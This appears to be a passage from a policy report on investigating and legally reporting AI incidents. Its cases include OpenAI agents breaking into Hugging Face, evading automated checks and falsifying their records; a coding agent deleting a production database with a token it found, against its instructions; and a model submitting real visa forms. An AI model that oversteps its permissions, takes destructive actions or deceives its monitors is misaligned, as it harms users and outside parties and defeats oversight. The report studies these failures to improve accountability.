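After the breach, METR called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants them to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned corrections would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its own work at OpenAI shows how much an investigation depends on each kind of access.

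| Access | What METR had at OpenAI | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Most transcripts and messages from 7 to 13 July | Reconstructing what the agents did and their stated purposes |
| The model version involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model | Replaying events with one condition changed |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Learning how the company chose and built the data |
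| Training records | Outside the scope | Tracing conduct to exercises and rewards |

AISI could rerun Mythos 5 to test whether a false belief about the target explained its behavior. METR could not rerun the research model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn access even from its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented the most informative experiments. A developer could instead keep one copy in an isolated system for supervised replays.

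Training records are the hardest to share because they contain some of a company's most valuable secrets. But investigators don't need to publish them, or even take them away. They could specify a comparison, such as training a small model with and without the impossible exercises, and watch the developer run it. Otherwise the public has to rely on the developer for the part of the explanation that determines whether the training needs to change.

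The developer knows its model better than outside investigators do. METR needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the datasets were built, and OpenAI could review millions of training records that METR never saw. But a company has reasons to make an incident look exceptional. OpenAI calls the breach "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description fits the combination of circumstances, but not the model's individual behaviors, which OpenAI says had been increasing during training.

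Invited investigators are also not completely independent. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. One commenter discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

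In NTSB investigations, only the board does the analysis, and a similar division of labour would suit these cases. The AI developer could explain its systems and run the training experiments, while investigators chose the transcripts and decided what to publish. Choosing the transcripts matters as much as writing the report, because OpenAI's first set left out about 70% of the relevant activity, apparently unintentionally.

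METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its arrangement with OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

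## Public databases of AI incidents

Few AI incidents get an investigation like METR's. For most, the fullest public account is a news story, and several databases collect these stories so that developers can learn from other companies' failures. The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation's accident archives. McGregor began work on it in late 2018, when companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody kept a shared record. By 27 July 2026 it held 1,597 incidents.

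### From a news story to Incident 1469

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, which worked because Railway's tokens allowed every kind of operation. The volume held both the live data and the backups. The agent's instructions prohibited running destructive commands without the user's approval. When asked to explain,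 it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy.

Anyone can submit such a story to the database by entering its link, title, author, date and full text. An editor follows the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) to file the story as a report, then decides separately whether it supports an incident. An incident requires a specific event with a harm or near harm, and the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The PocketOS deletion clearly meets both requirements. This version of the guide is newer than the PocketOS entry but keeps the main distinctions of the earlier version.

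The editor also checks whether the event already has a record, because a second article, a lawsuit or a recall about the same event belongs under the same number. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* was the first report under Incident 1469, and editors later added two more, including the Cyber Security News article. That article dates the deletion to Friday, 25 April, but the record uses 24 April, which was the Friday.

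AI Incident Database's *Cursor*, a page listing the incidents that involve the product, shows how editors classified this one.

| Field | Entry for Incident 1469 |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, Anysphere, Cursor |
| Deployer | PocketOS and its founder, Jer Crane |
| Harmed parties | PocketOS, its customers, car rental businesses |
| Systems involved | Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor, Railway's programming interface and storage volumes, and two general classes, "AI agent systems" and "Enterprise AI systems" |

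The entry gives the model's version, which many news stories omit. But there are no standard fields for Cursor's version and settings, the wording of the task, or the log of what the agent did. Anthropic would need most of these to reproduce the failure.

Other entries don't identify the model. In April 2025, Cursor's support chatbot invented a login policy, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. The record of this incident lists an "Unknown LLM developer". Editors aren't allowed to guess the developer from a system's style or popularity, which is sensible because a wrong guess would accuse the wrong company. But without the model's name, nobody can use the record to connect this failure with others involving the same model.

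### What the databases include

A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and stops itself. The guide also excludes errors that never get beyond testing or a private draft, and drops in performance that merely inconvenience customers. These rules would probably exclude a false sentence that a doctor deletes from an AI scribe's draft and most of the poor answers that Claude's server faults caused in 2025, though developers could learn from both.

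Many of the incidents that do qualify involve deliberate misuse. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 109 incidents that editors added between February and April 2026. The largest group was 22 scams that used fake or altered media, such as videos of well-known doctors selling miracle cures. Seven incidents, including the PocketOS deletion, involved agents or other software going wrong in ordinary work. Of the 988 incidents sorted by intent in the AI Incident Database, 416 were intentional. Developers may be able to make a model harder to misuse, but they learn little from such cases about why models fail at tasks they are supposed to do.

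The number of entries also depends on where editors look, so the totals are not failure rates. During those three months, Atherton searched news from south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed, which partly explains the rise in recorded Balkan scams. Another entry added in that period concerned a 2022 sinus operation in which a navigation system allegedly misled the surgeon.

Three other collections work differently. Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions and ways of classifying incidents.

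| Collection | Sources | What it includes | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News and other public documents that people submit and editors check | Alleged harm and near harm | Several schemes, none covering every entry |
| OECD's AI Incidents Monitor | News media | Actual harm as incidents, potential harm as hazards | Incident or hazard, with a stated reason |
| AIAAIC repository | Public reports and submissions | Sudden public events that cause or could cause harm | Its own scheme |
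| MIT's AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same incidents | Type of cause, risk area and severity |

Georgetown University research centre CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* warns that such differences make it hard to compare findings. The OECD's monitor also uses AI to write its summaries. One summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". According to Cyber Security News, however, the agent hit an obstacle partway through the task and took a dangerous way around it. A developer who relied on the OECD's summary might train the model to follow instructions better, when it needed training to check before deleting anything.

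The MIT AI Risk Repository gives a confidence level for each classification. But it classifies causes only by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The PocketOS deletion and a robotaxi driving past a school bus would therefore both be classified as unintentional, caused by an AI, and occurring after release.

### How an outsider infers a cause

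Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* describes a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which covers the technology in more detail. An annotator labels the system's goal, then the technology it used, then the technical failure, moving from what is usually public to what is usually secret. Each label comes with a passage from a report and can include a note on the annotator's reasoning. The annotator marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies, or "potential" if it probably does.

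Their example is the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after Facebook translated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. The news reports make the system's goal, translation, obvious. According to one report, Facebook had switched to neural networks for translation, which identifies the method. The quoted passages don't establish why the software mistranslated this phrase, though one mentions that Arabic's many dialects make it difficult to translate. The annotators therefore drew on similar incidents, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and on what experts know about languages with little training data. For the cause, they chose "limited training data" and "distributional bias" (roughly, data that represents some cases much better than others).

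This is an educated guess about how translation software tends to fail. It may well be right, but nobody had examined Facebook's model. Annotators also consult the labels on earlier incidents, so they may copy an early guess that was wrong. Separating known from potential labels helps, provided readers remember that "known" means the annotator was confident, not that an investigation confirmed the label.

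In the first trial of the AI Incident Database's *GMF* scheme, on about 12% of the database, annotators split their labels about evenly between known and potential causes of failure. The most common known cause in *GMF* is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. This label means that a system did badly on cases unlike those it had learned from, which is too broad for a developer to know what data to add. "Unsafe exposure or access", with 47, is more specific and would fit the PocketOS deletion as a known cause, because the reports describe the token. Claude's training may have made it likely to guess, but that would be a potential cause at best.

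Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents, 188 of which had GMF labels. They explain why causes so often stay uncertain:

- Journalists and editors rarely know how a company built or configured its system. Some stories cover many crashes of one type of car together, without details that would show whether the cars braked for no reason or misread a sign.
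- The company may not know either. A customer may have changed the system, and the logs may be incomplete or lost.
- An incident can last for years while the system changes. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is unclear when its faulty parts came into use.
- To say that AI caused a harm, someone has to judge what would have happened without it.

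Paeth and colleagues conclude that compulsory reporting would also leave gaps, and that databases should record uncertainty openly. They may be too pessimistic about the last difficulty, since engineers can often settle it with replays like the UK AI Security Institute's, though someone working from newspaper articles can't.

### Whether developers use the records

A developer can learn from an entry without knowing exactly what caused the incident. An engineer building a translation tool could look up the Facebook incident and test the tool on greetings in many Arabic dialects. The maker of another coding agent could check whether its product would delete a storage volume without asking.

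It is harder to tell how often this happens. McGregor writes that the database's work has enabled thousands of researchers, educators and engineers to build safer systems, but gives no example of a model that a developer changed because of an entry. McGregor also writes that, after eight years, the plan for companies and governments to collect and share incidents "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

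The AI Incident Database can record a company's response to an incident, and a training change would naturally be described there. One of the database's example responses is Facebook's removal of 610 accounts and dozens of pages belonging to a manipulation campaign. According to the commentary on that example, Facebook gave no details on preventing a recurrence.

The summary of Incident 1469 mentions that Railway helped recover the data and patched its safeguards, but it mentions no change by Anysphere or Anthropic. Railway's chief executive had replied publicly to the news of the deletion, so the company didn't need the database to learn about it. A collection of news stories is usually more useful to competitors than to the companies they cover.

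### Four incidents in company filings

Publicly traded American companies must report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so their filings are one way to check whether they acknowledge incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from the database to 21 such companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the following 12 months.

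| Closest match in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general language in the filings was often only loosely related to the incident, and it matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 incidents. Companies mostly reported an incident when it had a large cost or legal consequences. General Motors, for example, reported an impact of about $478 million from Cruise. A full reading of the filings for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure found nothing that the search had missed.

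The result doesn't show that companies illegally concealed incidents or failed to fix their models. Companies file these reports to tell investors what matters financially, and a single bad chatbot answer rarely matters to a company the size of Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. The search also left out company blogs, where developers often publish post-mortems. The study excluded another 243 incidents because the companies were private.

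In 222 of the 307 incidents, the same company had developed and deployed the system, so it could not blame a customer for failing to pass the finding back.

### Fear of lawsuits

McGregor attributes companies' silence to the legal risk of keeping honest records of harm. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as records of harm without describing anything as a harm.

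McGregor recommends that companies' lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. After a case like PocketOS, the requirement might be that an agent must ask before deleting a storage volume. Such a requirement would be more useful to the company's engineers than to a plaintiff, but other developers would still not learn how the failure happened.

Liability is probably one reason companies don't publish more about incidents, but it doesn't stop them altogether. OpenAI described in detail how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that it had found by searching its own logs. Silence also carries a legal risk. Authorities fined Cruise for its reporting of the San Francisco crash. Even without lawsuits, companies have a reason not to share findings, because they do the work while their competitors get much of the benefit. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*,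 by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues that a reporting system has to serve the interests of the people expected to report. Otherwise, even a legal duty may produce superficial reports.

McGregor contrasts AI with aviation, where people report failures because they trust the system to prevent the next one. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly and it involved no accident or crime.

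This protects a pilot's licence, but victims' families can still sue an aircraft manufacturer using their own evidence, though not the NTSB's report. The aviation industry therefore learns from its failures while its companies remain liable for them, which weakens the argument that AI companies cannot share findings until the threat of lawsuits goes away.

The comparison suggests protecting investigators' analysis and the people who report incidents, such as engineers or nurses, without excusing the company. But unlike a pilot, who can often explain what happened in the cockpit, a nurse usually can't see why a model gave a wrong answer, so a confidential report on AI would still have to be supplemented with the developer's logs.

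It is also uncertain how much of aviation's safety record comes from reporting. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and credits self-examination for part of the industry's safety. Better safety systems and training also contributed, and the figure doesn't separate their effects from those of reporting.

### Telling the developer directly

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared catalogue of software security weaknesses, helped inspire the AI Incident Database. It gives each weakness its own number, so that everyone can refer to the same fault. Software security also has a more direct channel, in which a researcher who finds a weakness reports it privately to the maker and allows time for a repair before publishing.

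After the PocketOS deletion, a flaw report to Anthropic could have included the task, the system prompt, the model version and the log of the agent's actions. Anthropic could then have put the model in the same situation 100 times, with a harmless copy of the data, and counted how often it deleted the volume without asking. This would also have made a good regression test for later models. Railway needed a different report about its tokens, and Anysphere needed one about why Cursor's safeguards had not stopped the command.

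Splitting one incident into three reports is harder than reporting an ordinary software fault to its maker. Language model faults are also less consistent. A tester can often trigger a security weakness every time, but a model may delete the volume in four runs out of 100 and ask for permission in the other 96. A developer that tries the task once and sees nothing wrong could easily close the report.

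Many AI failures do not involve security. Nobody attacked PocketOS, and Atherton lists the deletion with workflow failures, separately from cybersecurity. McGregor advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, because governments have long experience with security data and companies object less. This is politically realistic, but a narrow definition of security would leave out cases like PocketOS. McGregor also warns that forcing security methods onto other kinds of incident slows their adoption.

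In 2025, Paeth and colleagues wrote that AI incident reporting had no widely shared practice comparable to CVE, and in June 2026 McGregor still described the use of complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws as underdeveloped in policy. The clearest progress has come within single companies and industries. For example, Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak weakness, and ECRI has a network for reports on medical AI.

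After a developer corrects a flaw, the public entry could link to the flaw report and the results of the new test, so readers could see what changed in the model. The AI Incident Database already has a place for company responses.

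## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

Public databases depend on journalists and volunteers to discover incidents. A law can make a company report incidents that nobody outside it has noticed. In July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California and New York have since passed their own laws, and in October 2026 US federal agencies published voluntary guidance.

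The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. One covers high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring or medicine. The other covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The two state laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Duty to correct |
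|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Maker of a high-risk product to a national authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, generally 15 otherwise | Yes, for the product |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the EU's AI Office | The same | "Without undue delay" | The report must cover possible corrections |
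| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | None specific to the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | None specific to the incident |
| Federal guidance | AI developer to three federal agencies | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | Recommends stronger controls before a restart |

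Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### High-risk products in the EU

Article 73 requires the "provider", usually the product maker, to report as soon as it finds that its system caused a serious incident, or probably did, and no later than the deadline in the table. The first report may be incomplete. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the provider must then investigate immediately, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that wants to retrain its model quickly should therefore keep a copy of the version that failed.

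The harm can be indirect, so a wrong answer that misleads a doctor could count. But DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) states that one purpose of the reports is to create an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer such as a hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider (the product maker) first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The product maker therefore learns of the incident, but the company that trained the model may not. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give product makers technical documentation, but it does not require product makers to send incident findings back to those developers.

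EU medical device law already has its own reporting system, so if a high-risk AI system is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only about breaches of fundamental rights law, for example if the software discriminates against a group of patients. Manufacturers report injuries to the national device authority, generally within 15 days, or within 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health. Manufacturers therefore don't have to report the same injury twice, but the authorities that collect AI incident reports under Article 73 may not see most of the physical harm done by medical AI.

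### What the 2026 postponement changed

The European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. Shortly before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

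The postponement clearly covers Article 26, so hospitals do not yet have to tell product makers about serious incidents under the AI Act. Its effect on Article 73 is less clear, because that article is in a different chapter and its original start date may still formally apply. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so an authority would probably struggle to enforce it before the new dates.

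The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules applied, unless their makers significantly change the design. A company that retrains an old model after an incident could therefore bring its product under the Act, which gives it a reason to prefer a smaller fix.

### The most powerful models

The postponement doesn't affect Article 55, which has applied to developers of models with systemic risk since August 2025. It requires them to track and report serious incidents. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

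A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets out what "without undue delay" means. It uses the same 2-, 10- and 15-day limits as Article 73 and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The developer has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer's reports should include a root cause analysis and its planned response.

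The code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. If incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must reassess its whole safety framework. Hennis adds that developers can monitor public forums and software repositories for signs of problems.

Signatories also agree to make it easier for product makers and users to report serious incidents to them. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to addressing failures in a product built on another company's model, but the product maker still doesn't have to report them to the signatory.

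### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which a model, for example, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
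3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth part of California's definition of a reportable incident can apply when nobody has been harmed. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally used a different definition, but the amended act uses California's.

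The laws differ mainly in timing. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a New York developer cannot wait for its engineers to finish an investigation.

Both states ask for little information. A report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to name a cause, identify the model's version or propose a correction. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The question also matters in Illinois, which has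 adopted a similar framework.

Neither law requires a developer to correct its model after an incident, but both can enforce a correction indirectly. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer promised in its framework to retrain and retest a model after an incident, the state could hold it to that. However, developers write their own frameworks and can choose to promise less.

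### Control incidents under the federal guidance

In October 2026, the White House's new task force on advanced AI demanded that developers report their models' incidents immediately and promptly repair any damage. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process for such reports. Developers were therefore told to report incidents before there was an agreed way to do so.

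The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their guidance. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The definition generally excludes attacks in which a hacker steers the agent. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

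Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and nobody was harmed, so California's law would be unlikely to require a report. The incident looks like a control incident under the federal definition.

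The guidance also comes closer than the state laws to what engineers need. It recommends tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agent's actions, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. It also advises developers to strengthen controls before restarting the system. Companies can choose whether to follow the guidance.

A demand for immediate disclosure does little about slow detection. Anthropic took seven months to notice the break-in, and when another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company didn't detect it until late September. It told the police in early October.

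### The Hugging Face breach as a test

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The first three parts of the law's definition require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the breach was not known to have caused any of these. The fourth part, which covers deception, fits more closely, because METR found that agents tried to hide their actions from automated checks and that some falsified parts of their own records. The exclusion for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

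The breach would still have to show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The state's answer is defensible on that wording, but it means that hundreds of agents could attack an outside company without triggering the state's main reporting duty.

In August, about a week before California's legislative session ended, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two new laws from that session, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

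OpenAI formally notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legal scholars Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be, partly because the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If all of them had run on the unreleased research model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

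Which kinds of harm count is also disputed. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models doesn't obviously amount to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. The code of practice is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI does not seem to have reported every incident of this kind. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report about agents that took over a German website to use as a message board, or about others that targeted RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

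Hennis believed that OpenAI had reported the German website, probably because of the Commission's reply to questions about it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv's account is more likely to be right because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents.

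Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes how the authorities followed up OpenAI's report with an investigation of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It asked them about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The investigation could lead to a correction, but neither account mentions an order to change a model.

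The breach would clearly count as a control incident under the federal guidance. The guidance would probably also cover the events of late May, when OpenAI's agents left each other messages and reached the internet without permission. A report then would have described the same conduct about six weeks before the breach.

### A missed heart attack

In a hypothetical case, a company sells hospitals a triage assistant built on another company's general-purpose model. A woman arrives at an emergency department with nausea and jaw pain. The assistant marks her low priority, and she waits three hours before a doctor finds that she is having a heart attack. She survives with permanent heart damage. The model had learned from its training data to look mainly for chest pain, so the lasting fix is to retrain it.

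| Rules | Who must tell whom | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| EU device law, today | The seller tells the national device authority | The seller and the authority |
| AI Act, Article 26, from December 2027 | The hospital tells the seller, then the authorities | The seller and the authorities |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The model developer tells the AI Office, if it learns of the injury and its model has systemic risk | Usually before it starts |
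| US device rules, if they cover the assistant | The hospital tells the seller, which tells the FDA | The seller and the FDA |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | Before it starts |
| Federal guidance | Nobody, even voluntarily | Before it starts |

The state laws don't apply because a wrong answer is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense, and one injury is far below the catastrophic threshold. The seller has no duty under either law unless it trained a frontier model itself. The hospital could send a report as a member of the public, but the state offices don't have to review such reports. The federal guidance doesn't apply because the assistant did the task it was given and stayed within its operator's limits.

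Under EU and US device rules, the injury can lead the seller to correct its product, for example by adding a rule that sends anyone with jaw pain to a nurse immediately. But the model developer would hear about the case only if the seller chose to pass it on. Another company could build a telephone advice service on the same model and run into the same fault.

The law would close this gap if it required a product maker that concludes a model contributed to a serious incident to send the finding to the model's developer, with enough detail to reproduce it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends a system that covers the whole supply chain, partly because a developer cannot observe what happens to copies of a model that others have downloaded. It also objects to using the amount of computing power that went into a model to decide which companies must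 report. A smaller model with access to a hospital's records and the power to act on them may be more dangerous than a larger one that only answers questions.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. It argues that existing laws do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the industry learns from them. The brief makes seven recommendations, several of which respond directly to the Hugging Face breach:

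1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would remove the doubt about research models.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI chose to invite METR and set the limits of its work.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it.
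5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to make plans to fix failures, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The last recommendation matters most for whether the model changes. The others give investigators better information, but a developer could comply with all six without changing the model.

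A useful correction plan would have to be specific enough for someone else to check. If required to write one, the developer of the triage model might promise in its plan to add 3,000 cases of heart attacks without chest pain to its training data by March. It might also set a test on which the new version must catch 95% of such cases without sending many more healthy patients to the front of the queue. In June, the regulator would ask for the results and have an outside group repeat the test. If the new version failed, the developer would have to explain why and submit another plan.

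Such a requirement could also push companies towards fixes that are easy to document. A new filter is quick to install and easy to show an inspector, whereas retraining can take months and may not work the first time. The regulator would need staff who can judge whether a fix addresses the cause, and it should accept a plan that begins with experiments if the cause is still uncertain.

Current arrangements would also not be enough for sharing lessons. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a voluntary agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, and it is unclear how the companies use it.

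### Burden, secrecy and lawsuits

Wider reporting could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. If 30,000 agents take part in a test and one in a hundred crosses some minor limit, a rule requiring a separate report for each case would produce 300 reports. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated cases of one failure should count as one incident or many. For near misses, it would be more sensible to require one report for each suspected cause, including an estimate of how often the problem occurred. Serious incidents would still need individual reports.

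The burden of reporting is a weak objection to the present state laws, because they apply to only a handful of companies and exclude almost all AI incidents so far. Matias and Zhang are more concerned that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a detailed account of how agents escaped a test could help someone else attack the same weakness and may contain trade secrets. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, a list that does not include other developers.

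Both states also plan annual summaries of anonymised, combined information, and New York's first is due in 2028. If only two incidents qualify in a year, a summary detailed enough to help an engineer would reveal which companies were involved. A regulator could instead publish the general fault and a test for it, while keeping the method of attack confidential. For the visa applications, the test might use a practice website that fails to load while the real one is accessible.

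Companies also fear that plaintiffs will use a candid report against them in court, and Hoefer points out that prosecutors and regulators could use it too. To reassure developers, the EU's code of practice states that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission's reporting template has similar wording, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This wording may make companies more willing to report, but it doesn't stop a court from considering what a report contains.

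*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests a safe harbour that would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary version, it also describes a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they took part in good faith.

If the law protects companies that report incidents, a company could report one mainly to escape responsibility for it. A narrow safe harbour would avoid most of this by keeping only the report out of court. Anyone the incident had harmed could still use the logs, the witnesses and the facts. Federal law already treats the NTSB's accident reports in much the same way. A company that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection.

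Even a narrow version of this protection has a drawback, because injured people often cannot interpret a model's logs without the developer's explanation. That is a good reason to start with a pilot, as GovAI recommends. The pilot could keep a developer's report out of court only if the developer also completes its plan to correct the fault.
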